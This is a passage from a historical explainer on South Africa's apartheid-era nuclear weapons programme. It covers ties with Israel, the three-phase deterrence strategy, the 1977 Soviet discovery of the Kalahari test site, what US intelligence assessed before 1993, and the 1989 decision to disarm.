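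Minutes of one meeting, made public in 2010, record Botha expressing interest in the missiles if "the correct payload" was available, and Peres replying that it came in three sizes. The minutes do not identify the payload, and Peres, who was Israel's president when they were released, denied that Israel had ever negotiated over nuclear weapons with South Africa. Armstrong's memorandum shows that the South Africans wanted nuclear warheads, which makes an innocent reading harder to believe, but it does not prove that Israel agreed to supply them.

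No one has shown that South Africa ever received any warheads. Israel did supply it with tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase a bomb's yield, and Kelley dates the delivery of four containers to 1977. This delivery is hard to reconcile with President F. W. de Klerk's 1993 statement that South Africa had obtained no nuclear weapons materials from another country. However, none of South Africa's bombs used tritium, and Albright finds little evidence that Israel helped to design them. The two countries did cooperate on missiles, including an intermediate-range one, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks.

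### The three phases

The strategy has several dates because it went through several versions. In 1978 Brigadier John Huyser, an army planner, set out three options in a memorandum and recommended the most open one. Barletta and Ellington report that Botha approved a three-phase strategy in April, while he was still defence minister. *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb*, a 1993 Foreign Affairs article by de Villiers, Roger Jardine of the ANC and the American analyst Mitchell Reiss, dates the formal approval to October, when Botha was prime minister. He may have approved it twice. An Armscor working group under André Buys added detail in 1983, and in November 1986 the defence minister, Magnus Malan, approved the full official statement of the strategy, entitled "Kramat Capability".

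In the first phase the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons, and it also tried to confuse people. An internal memorandum quoted in *Apartheid and Aggression* recommended creating "a conflicting set of perceptions" about the country's capability, on the theory that more uncertainty would strengthen deterrence. Botha said in a 1979 speech that South Africa's enemies might find it had weapons they did not know about, and other ministers mentioned a "secret weapon". Israel, by contrast, kept repeating a single formula.

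The second phase would begin if the conventional military balance turned against South Africa. Several former officials thought that Cuban or Angolan troops crossing into Namibia would have been enough to trigger it. The government would then privately tell Western leaders about the bombs and ask them to intervene. Buys recalled that South African politicians could talk to Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, but neither was in office when Botha approved the strategy in 1978. Jimmy Carter was the American president, and only months earlier his government had pressed South Africa not to test a bomb.

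If private disclosure failed, the third phase was to announce the bombs publicly or test one underground. Buys described a further demonstration, in which an aircraft would explode a bomb over the ocean about 1,000 kilometres south of the country.

Planners also discussed using the bombs against troops who crossed the border. Buys said politicians never approved this. But the Kramat document listed threatening to use the bombs and using them on the battlefield among the options to consider in the third phase. De Klerk's later assurance that the bombs had no offensive purpose did not rule out battlefield use, since a government could call that defensive. Many in the ANC believed the apartheid government would have dropped the bombs on Black Africans to preserve white rule.

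None of this got past the first phase. Foreign Affairs attributes that to the absence of an overt military threat.

### Would Washington have come to the rescue?

The second and third phases relied on catalytic deterrence, which the political scientist Vipin Narang calls a "catalytic posture", to get American help against the Soviet Union and Cuba. For that to work, Washington had to learn of the weapons, believe that South Africa would test or announce them, prefer helping South Africa to punishing it, and act before the war was lost.

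South Africa could meet the first condition by telling Washington, but after years of sending contradictory signals it might also have had to show proof. Armscor officials told Albright that only a deliverable bomb would have been taken seriously. *Apartheid and Aggression* disagrees, because the threat was to carry out a test, and a crude device was enough for that. If Armscor was right and Kelley's dates are correct, South Africa had no convincing weapon to show between 1982 and 1988, when the war in Angola was at its most dangerous.

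The threat to test was fairly believable because a test would have brought more sanctions, whereas a nuclear attack on Soviet-backed forces could have led to South Africa's destruction. Former officials said that the device could be ready within days of an order, but the test site was less ready. South Africa had sealed the shafts in 1977, and at least one contained water. The foreign minister, Pik Botha, had promised Reagan that South Africa would not test without telling Washington first. That promise suited the strategy, which depended on giving the United States a chance to prevent the test.

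The hardest condition to meet was that Washington would choose to help. In August 1977, when Western governments thought South Africa was about to test, they put pressure on it. The French foreign minister warned of "grave consequences", which implied that France might cancel a contract for nuclear power reactors. This is an imperfect guide, since South Africa was not facing an invasion and had not asked for anything in return. But South Africans also remembered 1975, when in their view the United States had encouraged them to enter Angola and then abandoned them. A 1984 CIA assessment said that a threat to test would "put the United States in an awkward position", which does not mean that it would have helped.

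It is hard to imagine an American president sending troops to defend apartheid, particularly after nuclear blackmail, but one could much more easily have helped by asking Moscow to restrain Cuba. Buys described South Africa's aim in similarly modest terms, as getting the West to take the pressure off.

Even that might have come too late. South Africa would have started the second phase only once it was losing, and in 1975 the Cubans had needed only weeks to change the course of the war. The United States would have had to decide what to do and then persuade the Soviet Union and Cuba. If South Africa saw no result in the meantime, it would have moved on to the third phase. The eventual agreement on a Cuban withdrawal took months of talks in 1988.

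A plan with this many conditions can fail even if each is likely to hold. If the four conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the plan would work about 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The real chances are unknown and the conditions were surely not independent, but my guess is that the third had well below a 70 per cent chance.

Even a poor chance of success might have seemed worth taking if the programme was cheap enough. Foreign Affairs puts its total cost at about 750 million rand, less than 0.5 per cent of the defence budget, though the ANC doubted that figure.

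The first phase may also have influenced Cuba without any American help. A South African ambassador, Victor Zazeraj, said that Jorge Risquet, Fidel Castro's senior adviser on Africa, told him in 2010 that Cuban commanders had believed South Africa's artillery carried nuclear warheads. South Africa had no nuclear artillery, but according to Zazeraj, this belief kept the Cubans away from the Namibian border. Castro wrote that his troops moved at night in groups of no more than 1,000, in case South Africa used nuclear weapons. His account is better evidence because it does not depend on a South African's memory of a conversation, but it describes troops who took precautions and still advanced.

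### The shed over the test shaft

In the late 1980s Armscor returned to the Kalahari test site to check whether the old shafts were usable, because the government had asked how quickly South Africa could carry out an underground test. Armscor built a shed over one shaft, pumped out the water and lowered a probe, which showed that the shaft was intact. Kelley dates this work to 1987 and 1988, and Barletta and Ellington date it to between June and October 1988, but Albright places it in the mid-1980s.

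Some South African officials believed that Western or Soviet intelligence saw the shed and concluded that South Africa was serious. They thought this led Western governments to press the Soviet Union and Cuba to leave Angola. If they were right, catalytic deterrence worked before South Africa formally began its second phase.

Armscor's precautions suggest it was not trying to send a signal. Soldiers held target practice nearby as cover, and workers took the water away in containers because a wet patch in the desert might have alerted foreign analysts. When IAEA inspectors came in 1993, their hosts at first told them the building was a garage, and someone had placed a stand for draining engine oil over the shaft. Kelley thinks the work was meant to reassure South Africa's own government that the third phase was still possible.

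Armscor must still have known that the site was a risky place to keep a secret, since American and Soviet satellites had been watching it since 1977. A government that wanted foreigners to notice might also have hidden the work badly on purpose. But the claim that anyone responded rests on South African officials' beliefs, and Albright offers no confirmation from Washington or Moscow. The timing is also weak evidence, because South Africa, Angola and Cuba were already negotiating by the summer of 1988, and the war was a burden on all three.

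### Strategy or momentum?

Former officials disagree about whether the bombs had any real purpose. David Steward, later de Klerk's chief of staff, called the idea of gaining political leverage from them "completely cock-eyed". *Apartheid and Aggression* questions such remarks, because officials who wanted to rejoin the international community had good reason to play down their strategy. It argues that the bombs made South Africa bolder in Angola by giving it a way to limit Soviet escalation. It counts three major South African operations there in 1977–79 and 14 in 1980–82, with later ones going deeper and lasting longer.

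The bomb may not have caused this striking increase. Botha was more hawkish than Vorster, the cautious prime minister he replaced in 1978. The army was also acquiring new equipment, and policy began to grow more aggressive in 1979, before Melba was ready that November. Very few people knew about the programme, so most commanders who wanted to go further into Angola cannot have been relying on it.

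In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) draws on dozens of interviews and finds only partial support for a security explanation. The timing of the main decisions fits the growing threat, but the threat was remote and the thinking about how to use the bombs was confused. He also considers the influence of the nuclear establishment, which secrecy strengthened by keeping critics out, but politicians made the decisive choices both to build the bombs and to give them up. A third explanation, which combines economic incentives with sensitivity to foreign pressure, also partly fits the evidence.

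Kelley puts much more weight on the organisations involved. He quotes a South African colleague, "They did it because they could", and notes that the armed forces never specified what yield they wanted. That is odd for a weapon meant for battle, but less so for one meant to impress Washington, because any nuclear explosion would have done that.

The order of events supports Kelley's account of the early years. The government approved a nuclear explosive and a test site in 1974, and its scientists had built a device before Botha approved a strategy for using one. But Armstrong's memorandum shows that at least one senior officer saw a military use for nuclear weapons in 1975. The strategic explanation is stronger after 1977. The mining rationale no longer convinced anyone abroad, and the government, worried about Angola, kept paying for bombs even though it had been caught preparing a test.

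Momentum explains the program's last years better. In 1985 Botha limited the arsenal to seven bombs of the existing type, but Armscor obtained money that same year to work on more advanced implosion weapons. It built a new complex for them, Advena, next to Circle. Armscor told Albright that such research helped keep its scientists interested in maintaining the older bombs. Kelley adds that without a new project, many of them would have lost their jobs once the seventh bomb was finished.

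## How was South Africa's test site found in 1977?

A Soviet reconnaissance satellite photographed South Africa's nuclear test site in late July 1977, when the country had drilled the test shafts but did not yet have enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The site was at Vastrap, a weapons range in the Kalahari desert south of the Botswana border. The Soviet Union alerted Western governments in early August. By 22 August South Africa had privately promised the United States not to carry out a nuclear test.

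### August 1977, day by day

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent his message to President Jimmy Carter on 6 August. He asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Britain, France and West Germany received similar messages. The Telegraph's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* dates Brezhnev's letter to the British prime minister, James Callaghan, to 8 August. In that letter, Brezhnev identified the Kalahari site but cited only "available information" as his source.

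Also on 8 August, the Soviet news agency TASS made the accusation public. That day, the acting secretary of state, Warren Christopher (1977), told Carter that the United States had "no evidence" of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else in South Africa. But he knew about the enrichment plant and thought it could supply a small weapons programme.

Two days later Christopher sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev. The draft, in *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout. It also complained that Moscow had gone to the press, when Washington had raised sensitive nuclear questions with the Soviet Union privately. South Africa had by then given a first assurance that it would use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. This settled little, because India had described its 1974 nuclear explosion as peaceful.

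American intelligence then checked the site with an aircraft and a satellite, according to the Wilson Center's *Spies in South Africa*. On 13 August, State Department official Philip Farley (1977) wrote in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility, though he could not tell whether a test was imminent. He wanted France, the main supplier of equipment for South Africa's nuclear power programme, to join the United States in asking to inspect the site. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it.

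Farley expected a refusal, since he thought South Africa would admit inspectors only if the site had some other purpose. He was prepared to let South Africa dismantle the site without admitting what it was for, if it also renounced testing, accepted full safeguards and joined the NPT. He also wanted to contact Israel to make sure it did not associate itself with South Africa over the matter.

American officials had little time, because a United Nations conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on 22 August and they expected demands there for severe measures. Brand Fourie, the head of South Africa's foreign ministry, responded calmly to an American message and would not contact his foreign minister or prime minister immediately. On 19 August, Henry Richardson (1977) told his superiors at the National Security Council in *South African Nuclear Problem* that the South Africans were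 stonewalling. He suspected that they were clearing the site of incriminating material or, less probably, preparing an early explosion.

The United States gave up insisting on an inspection that same day, although it had a team ready to fly. It would take South Africa's word if the government affirmed three things, which the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977) lists:

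- South Africa did not have nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop them for any purpose, peaceful or otherwise
- the Kalahari facility was not for testing nuclear explosives
- there would be no nuclear explosive testing of any kind in South Africa

Carter cared more about preventing a test than about getting an honest account of the site. He wrote on a memorandum, "If they have to lie about what their plans were let them do so" (quoted in Charles Pierce, *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew to a Nuclear-Armed South Africa*, 2023). His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, rejected a demand to dismantle the site as "too much to ask".

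Other governments also applied pressure, including France with its warning over the reactor contract. Britain planned its own representations alongside the American ones. *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023) summarises a Foreign Office file that mentions a stormy meeting at which South African officials denied everything.

South Africa accepted the three assurances in time for the Americans to publicise them at Lagos. Prime Minister John Vorster then said in a speech in Cape Town on 24 August that his government was still seriously considering the NPT and was willing to discuss it with the United States. On 26 August the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) sent its embassies a cable denying any intention to build a weapon and repeating the promise not to test, with Vorster's speech attached. Early in September Carter approved another approach to South Africa, asking it to commit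 publicly to the treaty and put its enrichment plant under IAEA safeguards, but it did neither until 1991.

### What the photographs showed

The fullest published account of the physical evidence is Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's *South Africa* (1977), which analysts at the American weapons laboratory completed that September. No single structure identified the site. The analysts relied on how the parts fitted together:

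| What they saw | Why it suggested a nuclear test | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-metre steel tower over a hole up to 2 metres wide, inside a high screen | The tower could lower a device into the ground | It had no separate hoist house and no visible cage or bucket |
| A drill rig about 1 kilometre away | The hole was too wide for instruments alone, and the Soviet Union had once spaced its test holes similarly | Workers were lining the hole unusually slowly |
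| A probable concrete pad 2.8 kilometres from the tower, under a plastic dome | Instruments there could record an explosion | There were no instrument trailers or signs of buried cable |
| A 72-metre antenna at the support camp | It could transmit a firing signal | It might have been an oversized radio mast |

The analysts also considered less alarming explanations. A mine would not have needed the domed pad or unusual security, and the analysts saw no ore body. A missile site would have needed propellant storage, and its launch tower was unlikely to stand over a hole. They concluded that the site was being built for underground nuclear tests, but could not rule out a dummy built for political effect.

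They badly underestimated the depth of the shafts. From the type of tower and a count of the steel casing delivered to the rig, they put the depths at no more than 150 metres and about 77.5 metres, but the shafts were 385 and 216 metres deep. They calculated that a 20-kiloton explosion needed 270 metres of ground above it, and the depth needed rises with the cube root of the yield. Shafts of the estimated depths could contain only about 3.5 and 0.5 kilotons, which seemed too small for a useful first test. By the laboratory's figures, the actual shafts could have contained almost 60 and about 10 kilotons.

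The site was also strangely easy to see. South Africa had scraped the roads and boundaries clear, marked the runway boldly and left the perimeter lightly guarded. The Livermore analysts thought South Africa might have wanted the site discovered. Kelley blames poor security at the Atomic Energy Board, which he says caused the government extreme embarrassment. His explanation fits South Africa's behaviour better, because the government denied the site's purpose and abandoned it. The government also had not yet adopted a strategy in which discovery would have been useful.

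### A test without a nuclear explosion

Photographs of the test site could not show whether South Africa had a nuclear device to explode there. The Livermore analysts found no hard evidence that it had made or bought fissile material, and South Africa actually had very little. Its enrichment plant began running in full only in March 1977, according to Barletta and Ellington, and did not produce enough uranium for one device until November 1979.

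The Atomic Energy Board had therefore planned a "cold" test for August 1977. It had built a full-size gun-type device and loaded it with depleted uranium, which is what remains after enrichment removes most of the uranium-235. Depleted uranium is physically and chemically the same as enriched uranium but cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The engineers could have fired one piece into the other to check the mechanism and rehearse the procedure without causing a nuclear explosion.

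So when governments rushed to prevent a nuclear explosion in August, South Africa was at least two years away from being able to carry one out. It could truthfully say that it had no nuclear explosive, in the narrow sense that its device had no suitable core. Its statements about its intentions and the site were false.

### Why Washington had not acted first

The United States had probably photographed the site before Brezhnev wrote. The Livermore analysts mention that photographs from 4 July already showed the screen around the tower, more than a month before Christopher told Carter there was no evidence. One of the shafts had been finished since 1976.

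The Telegraph suggests that the Americans had such images and failed to tell Britain until after Brezhnev's letter. It is more likely that nobody had recognised the site than that they knowingly kept a secret from their closest ally, as this account implies. If they had known about the site, Christopher would also have been misleading his own president in a secret memorandum, and the State Department would have had no obvious reason to ask Moscow for coordinates. Analysts may not have examined that part of the film, or it may not have reached them yet. The documents released so far do not show which, so the failure could be anything from carelessness to an ordinary delay in searching a very large desert.

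### Had Dieter Gerhardt already told Moscow?

Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, had been spying for Soviet military intelligence since the early 1960s. After his release from prison, he told his story to the journalist Ronen Bergman, who published it in *Treasons of conscience* (2000). Gerhardt had arranged a visit to the Kalahari site, photographed it and sent the photographs to the Soviet Union. Bergman writes that Gerhardt's information and the satellite evidence both alarmed the Soviet leadership in 1977, but he does not date the visit.

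The Wilson Center's account gives a different order, in which the satellite photographed the site first and Gerhardt, a naval officer, then confirmed the finding. He would have had to work quickly, because about two weeks separated the photographs from Brezhnev's message, and he normally hid microscopic negatives in letters that he posted to addresses in Europe. An earlier visit seems more plausible, unless his confirmation arrived after Brezhnev had sent the message.

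An informant would also explain why the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa was completing work on a nuclear weapon, which photographs of a drill rig could not establish. However, the Soviet Union had a propaganda motive for putting the case strongly, and the claim was exaggerated, since the weapon still lacked its uranium. South African counterintelligence looked for a human source that year. It put Gerhardt on its first list of suspects, then removed him because some of the leaked material was beyond his official access. Gerhardt told Bergman that he had been breaking into colleagues' safes.

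Gerhardt probably gave Moscow information about the site, but the claim that he did so before the satellite found the site is based on his own word and on guesses about timing.

### Why the Soviet Union shared what it knew

The Soviet Union could find the site but had little power to close it. The United States and France supplied South Africa's nuclear industry, so they could threaten to withhold supplies. Moscow also had its own reasons to fear a South African bomb. The Livermore analysts could imagine South Africa using one to threaten the Cuban troops in Angola.

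TASS accused Israel, the United States and other NATO members of helping South Africa, just before a conference in Lagos that African governments would attend. The Soviet government seems to have wanted both to stop the test and to score a propaganda victory, since it wrote to Carter privately before making the accusation public. The accusation may have made the private appeal more effective, because Western governments now had to show that they were not accomplices. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) records officials' concern about their ability to moderate demands at Lagos if South Africa gave no public assurances.

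By sharing the discovery, Moscow revealed something about how much detail its satellites could photograph, which it evidently thought was acceptable. An American intelligence official quoted in a newspaper report of 30 August 1977, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, inferred that the satellites were carrying new high-resolution cameras made by Carl Zeiss in East Germany. Despite Moscow's cooperation, Moscow radio was still accusing the West on 24 August of helping to arm South Africa.

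### Did exposure slow the programme?

South Africa cancelled the test, which would have been a rehearsal, and sealed the shafts. *Information Items* (Brzezinski, 1977) summarised for Carter an American intelligence assessment of 22 August, which had found no credible Western threat that would stop South Africa from testing once it had decided to. The Wilson Center regards the cancellation as disproving that finding. But the assessment assumed that South Africa could explode a device within weeks, and the cancellation of a rehearsal does not show whether the same pressure would have stopped a live test.

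For the same reason, the cancellation probably delayed the programme very little. Its pace depended on the supply of enriched uranium, and the enrichment plant kept running. The engineers finished their next device, Melba, before the plant had made enough uranium to load it. South Africa did lose the chance to try out its equipment at full scale, and it could no longer prepare a live test at the site out of view of foreign satellites.

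It is harder to judge whether exposure pushed South Africa towards weapons. The Nuclear Weapon Archive places the official shift to a strategic nuclear capability in 1977, and the government approved a strategy in 1978. The discovery discredited the mining explanation, but the war in Angola had already given South Africa another reason to want a deterrent, and Armstrong's memorandum on nuclear missiles was two years old. I think South Africa would probably have moved towards weapons even without the crisis, though perhaps a little later or under a different name.

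On 25 August, Brzezinski passed on the State Department's view, in another *Information Items* memorandum (1977), that publicity about the test site might have done South Africa nearly as much good as a test. The department thought the country could now stockpile devices secretly, while friends and enemies remained unsure whether it was a nuclear power. Six days later, the South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported home on a *Washington Post* article that called the country the seventh nuclear power, "even though it will not be recognized as such". The strategists of 1978 arrived at much the same idea, though there is no proof that this influenced them.

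The clearest change was that South Africa hid its work more carefully. The Atomic Energy Board had left its test site in plain view, whereas Armscor, which took over the weapons in 1979, carefully concealed its Circle plant. American agencies had already lost confidence in what they knew. In *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, written about eight months after the discovery, they admitted they were "far from certain what the South Africans are up to".

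## What did Western intelligence know before South Africa's 1993 admission?

From 1977 American intelligence agencies believed that South Africa was working towards nuclear weapons, and by 1983 the CIA thought it either had some or could assemble them very quickly. The agencies knew much less about the number or condition of any weapons. *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) collects declassified American documents on the subject from 1956 to 1993. The table compares some of the main judgements with what is now known, mostly from Barletta and Ellington.

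| Date | What American analysts thought | What was true | Where they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–77 | They could not identify the enrichment process in 1970. By 1975 they thought it resembled a West German jet-nozzle method | It was a related method that spun the gas inside a fixed tube | Capability, but only in detail |
| August 1977 | Foreign pressure might delay a bomb but would not end the programme. They assumed that South Africa could test "within a matter of weeks" | The programme continued until 1989, but no device had a highly enriched uranium core until November 1979 | Timing |
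| Spring 1978 | Chances were "better than even" that it had made enough highly enriched uranium for weapons, or soon would | The plant had released its first small quantity in January. One bomb's worth took until November 1979 | Timing and quantity |
| Spring 1978 | It was "60- to 70-percent probable" that South Africa would accept the NPT or something similar soon after making its own research-reactor fuel, due that year | It joined in 1991 | Intention and timing |
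| January 1980 | There was "likely" enough uranium for "one or several devices" | There was enough for one | Number, if anything |
| March 1983 | South Africa had nuclear devices or could assemble them "on very short notice" | It had Melba and one Armscor device | Not wrong, but gave no number |
| October 1984 | It "probably has the capability to produce nuclear weapons on short notice" | It planned to have seven, and Armscor had built about two, possibly neither of them usable | Number and status |

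### Better on capability than on intention

The CIA missed the beginning of the programme. In March 1971 its analysts reported no evidence of work related to nuclear weapons. That month the minister of mines authorised the small project on "peaceful" explosives.

Analysts gradually learned more about South Africa's enrichment process. In the jet-nozzle method, gas flows around a tight curve and the heavier molecules move to the outside. The exact technique mattered less than how far the plant could enrich uranium. In November 1976, analysts concluded from published photographs that it could exceed 20 per cent. They had expected a more complicated layout that would have kept it below 4 per cent. But they did not expect South Africa to need such high enrichment. That year, the Atomic Energy Board's weapons team tested a full-size gun-type device with a natural-uranium projectile.

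The discovery of the Kalahari test site changed analysts' view of South Africa's intentions. In *South Africa: Policy Considerations Regarding a Nuclear Test* (1977), they judged that the government planned to go through every stage of a weapons programme, including a test. They had "almost no direct evidence" of what the military thought, and reasoned mainly from what they knew of the Afrikaners, the white group that dominated the government. They saw a "somewhat better than even chance" that the country's leaders would be flexible about timing. Most thought only an actual explosion would satisfy Prime Minister Vorster. A minority thought he might be content with the ability to set one off, which was closer to the policy South Africa adopted.

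*South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* (1978) judged it "50- to 60-percent probable" that South Africa would now try to design a weapon it could trust without a test. That was broadly right. The paper was less accurate about strategy. It considered whether South Africa might put off a test indefinitely while taking small, visible steps towards one to win concessions from the West, but judged this unlikely because the leadership "does not tolerate ambiguity well enough to be comfortable with such a strategy". At about the same time, P. W. Botha approved a strategy that began with deliberate ambiguity. The paper also concluded that South Africa had apparently stopped counting on the West to rescue it, but the second and third phases of Botha's strategy depended on the West doing so.

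Their forecast about the NPT failed partly because South Africa did not start using its own reactor fuel on schedule. By January 1980 analysts believed South Africa had decided not to use the fuel, because doing so would reveal that its plant could make highly enriched uranium.

American analysts had also come much closer to understanding the strategy. *South Africa: Defense Strategy in an Increasingly Hostile World* (1980) described a policy of "calculated ambiguity" and suggested that South Africa might hope its weapons would encourage the West to intervene. It predicted that the programme would stay secret unless the country's security deteriorated drastically. If South Africa had ever told Washington about its bombs, the disclosure would have been more believable but less of a shock, because American analysts had already largely guessed it.

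The agencies lost track of the work after Armscor took it over. The CIA's *New Information on South Africa's Nuclear Program* (1983) gave good details about the 1970s, including the use of modified naval guns, an expected yield of 20 kilotons and the scientists' belief that they did not need a test. But the CIA had "no direct indication" of any activity since the Kalahari discovery, and it passed on a report that Vorster had ordered a halt. In fact, Armscor had opened its Circle plant in May 1981 and built its first device the next year.

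The Wilson Center's summary of *Trends in South Africa's Nuclear Security Policies and Programs* (1984) calls the October 1984 judgement accurate, but adds that the agencies may not have known about the decision to build seven bombs. The judgement's accuracy depends on when South Africa built its weapons, which is disputed. By Barletta and Ellington's dates, the analysts understated what South Africa had, while by Kelley's, even "short notice" overstated how ready it was.

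### Why the estimates stayed vague

South Africa's civilian nuclear programme was real, so it made better cover than Israel's textile factory. South Africa was one of the world's largest uranium producers and had a commercial reason both to enrich uranium and to keep its method secret. The 1978 analysts accepted that commercial reasons could explain the secrecy. They were more suspicious of a separately guarded site at Pelindaba, where a division of the Atomic Energy Board was supposedly developing a new type of power reactor. The buildings were too large for the research the division reported, and their layout allowed for dangerous experiments. The analysts concluded that the site was probably for weapons development. The board had in fact built weapons laboratories at Pelindaba.

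Analysts could learn little from South Africa's budget. The government published no figures for nuclear weapons, and the analysts calculated that it could easily fit even $100 million into an $11 billion national budget.

The enrichment plant, next to Pelindaba at Valindaba, was harder to assess. Aerial photographs showed space for an estimated 329 groups of equipment, but analysts did not know how South Africa had connected them. In one model, uranium reached 90 per cent enrichment in a single pass through the plant, while in another it needed repeated passes, which was more difficult. Analysts suspected that the plant was meant for high enrichment because it was far too big for a demonstration and too small to fuel even one of the country's planned power reactors.

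Estimates of the plant's output were mostly guesswork. The 1978 analysts thought it could probably make several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if South Africa used it only for that. The Wilson Center also quotes a CIA conclusion that the plant could supply "several nuclear devices per year". But the 55 kilograms for Melba took about 22 months from the first withdrawal, a rate of only 30 kilograms a year. A runaway chemical reaction shut the plant in August 1979, and South Africa withdrew no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. In 1983 the CIA suggested that the plant had run long enough to supply several weapons, but the released text does not mention the stoppage.

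American analysts used satellite images in 1978 to estimate that the second shaft at South Africa's Kalahari test site was between 169 and 227 metres deep. It was 216 metres deep. But South Africa never carried out a nuclear test there, which would have proved it had a bomb, and American experts could not agree on whether a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 was a nuclear explosion. A technical study written soon after the Kalahari discovery, and published by the National Security Archive, cited a "paucity of information" and criticised the tendency to assume that every new nuclear state would follow "a single defined path".

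Spies could have filled some of these gaps, but few people took part in the important decisions. American analysts believed that Vorster usually settled difficult questions informally with a handful of ministers and officials before taking them to the cabinet. The CIA did have people in the country. The Globalist's *How Israel Helped a Then Rogue State Go Nuclear* draws on interviews with one of them, Tyler Drumheller, a clandestine officer in Pretoria. Richelson thinks the 1983 memorandum almost certainly relied on a human source, but most of that source's information was several years old.

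Analysts could not tell whether South African officials were boasting or leaking secrets. In July 1974 the vice-president of the Atomic Energy Board said South Africa could make nuclear weapons, and the CIA correctly disagreed. In 1976 another board official said the country would have to make an atom bomb. CIA analysts suggested that he and others who made similar remarks might be trying to impress foreigners, but by then South Africa was drilling test shafts.

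The government also lied outright. Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, quotes a secret memorandum that the foreign ministry gave the United States in May 1981, the month Circle opened. The ministry described the country's nuclear work as peaceful, but said that signing the NPT would "set the minds of its would-be attackers at rest". A country without bombs could honestly have made the same argument, since doubt about whether it had them would protect it too.

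South Africa kept up the deception for 20 months after it joined the NPT in July 1991. The treaty did not require it to admit to past weapons work. For part of those 20 months, CIA and State Department analysts disagreed over whether it had declared all its enriched uranium.

### Did anyone penetrate the programme?

Richelson concludes that American intelligence failed to penetrate the weapons programme. But Pabian, who followed it for the US Department of Energy for more than 20 years, writes that its size and sophistication were no "major shock" to American specialists in 1993. In his view, they had mostly stopped asking whether South Africa would or could build weapons, and were asking how far it had got. Both can be largely right, because an enrichment plant, a test site and a record of unconvincing denials can make an agency confident that a country has nuclear weapons, even if no source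 inside the programme can tell it how many. The CIA was roughly in this position by 1983.

The day after de Klerk's speech, the CIA's *South Africa: Nuclear Weapons Program Disclosed* (1993) said he wanted to settle "lingering questions" and described the announcement as an apparent "good-faith effort to come clean".

Still, "strongly suspected" fits the released American documents better than "knew". In 1983 the CIA had not established whether South Africa had assembled its devices. Richelson's list of the main sites that American intelligence watched includes Pelindaba, Valindaba and the Kalahari range, but not Circle, where Armscor was building the bombs. The US government may have withheld better information to protect its sources, such as the intercepted communications that Richelson thinks the 1984 estimate partly relied on. An agency outside the United States could also have known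 more.

People without access to classified information could reach much the same conclusion. In the year South Africa began taking its bombs apart, Cobb (1990), an American army major, argued from published sources in *Does South Africa Have A Nuclear Bomb In Its Basement?* that the country probably had a bomb and that the United States and other powers were allowing it to deny this. He still called the matter "an unconfirmed mystery". He also thought South Africa's artillery could deliver nuclear shells, but the country had no such shells.

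### What Britain, Israel and the Soviet Union knew

British officials understood in 1977 that South Africa could adapt its enrichment plant to make uranium for weapons, according to the archive summary of a confidential note in *Pages 22-23 from FCO 452131* (2023). This capability did not show whether South Africa had a bomb. The officials seem to have relied heavily on other governments, since the Soviet Union had told them about the test site. *Pages 124-126 from FCO 105259* (2023) summarises what a White House official told them about the 1979 flash. The Americans were also short of information. In *Pages 40-41 from FCO 105259* (2023), they asked a foreign government for anything it knew about the event, including unusual air or ground movements.

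Israel was probably better informed than any Western government, because it had discussed missiles with South Africa and supplied it with tritium. The CIA reported in 1983 that military officials from the two countries met every four to six months, but it had little confirmed information about nuclear cooperation beyond a 1963 sale of ten tons of South African uranium to Israel. Israel's nuclear archives are sealed, so outsiders cannot check whether it knew how many bombs South Africa had.

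The Soviet Union had a spy, the naval officer Dieter Gerhardt, as well as its satellites. But he worked outside the nuclear programme and was arrested in January 1983, only months after Armscor finished its first device, so he could have told Moscow very little about the later arsenal.

South African officials destroyed the last papers on nuclear weapons policy on the day of de Klerk's speech. In *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, the archivist Verne Harris lists unanswered questions, including why the government reopened the Kalahari site and whether Armscor was preparing warheads for missiles. He accepts that some technical information could help others build a bomb, but argues that this does not justify keeping everything secret.

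## Why did South Africa disarm, and how did it prove it?

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, ordered a study of how South Africa could dismantle its nuclear weapons, and approved the resulting plan in November. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, gave two reasons for the decision. The threat from Angola had receded, so the bombs were no longer needed and could become a liability. Foreign governments had also begun to take political reform in South Africa seriously, so joining the NPT now offered real benefits.

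### Why 1989?

The settlement in Angola and Namibia is a well-supported cause, because it removed the danger that the three-phase strategy was meant to meet. De Klerk cited reduced regional threats in his 1993 speech to parliament. NTI names the departure of Cuban forces, Namibia's independence and the dissolution of the Soviet Union as the events that made the 1989 decision possible. None of the three was complete at the time. Namibia became independent in March 1990, the last Cuban troops left Angola in May 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. But the Cuban withdrawal was well under way by November 1989. Troops had begun leaving in January under an agreement signed in December 1988, which required about half of the 50,000 to be gone by 1 November.

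Still, peace alone did not stop the programme. Armscor kept finishing bombs through 1988 and 1989, and Barletta and Ellington report that it planned to replace all seven with upgraded versions by 2000. Stumpf thinks Botha's 1985 decision to stop at seven may have been the first sign of a turnaround. But the decision is weak evidence of a wish to disarm, since the strategy never needed more than a few bombs.

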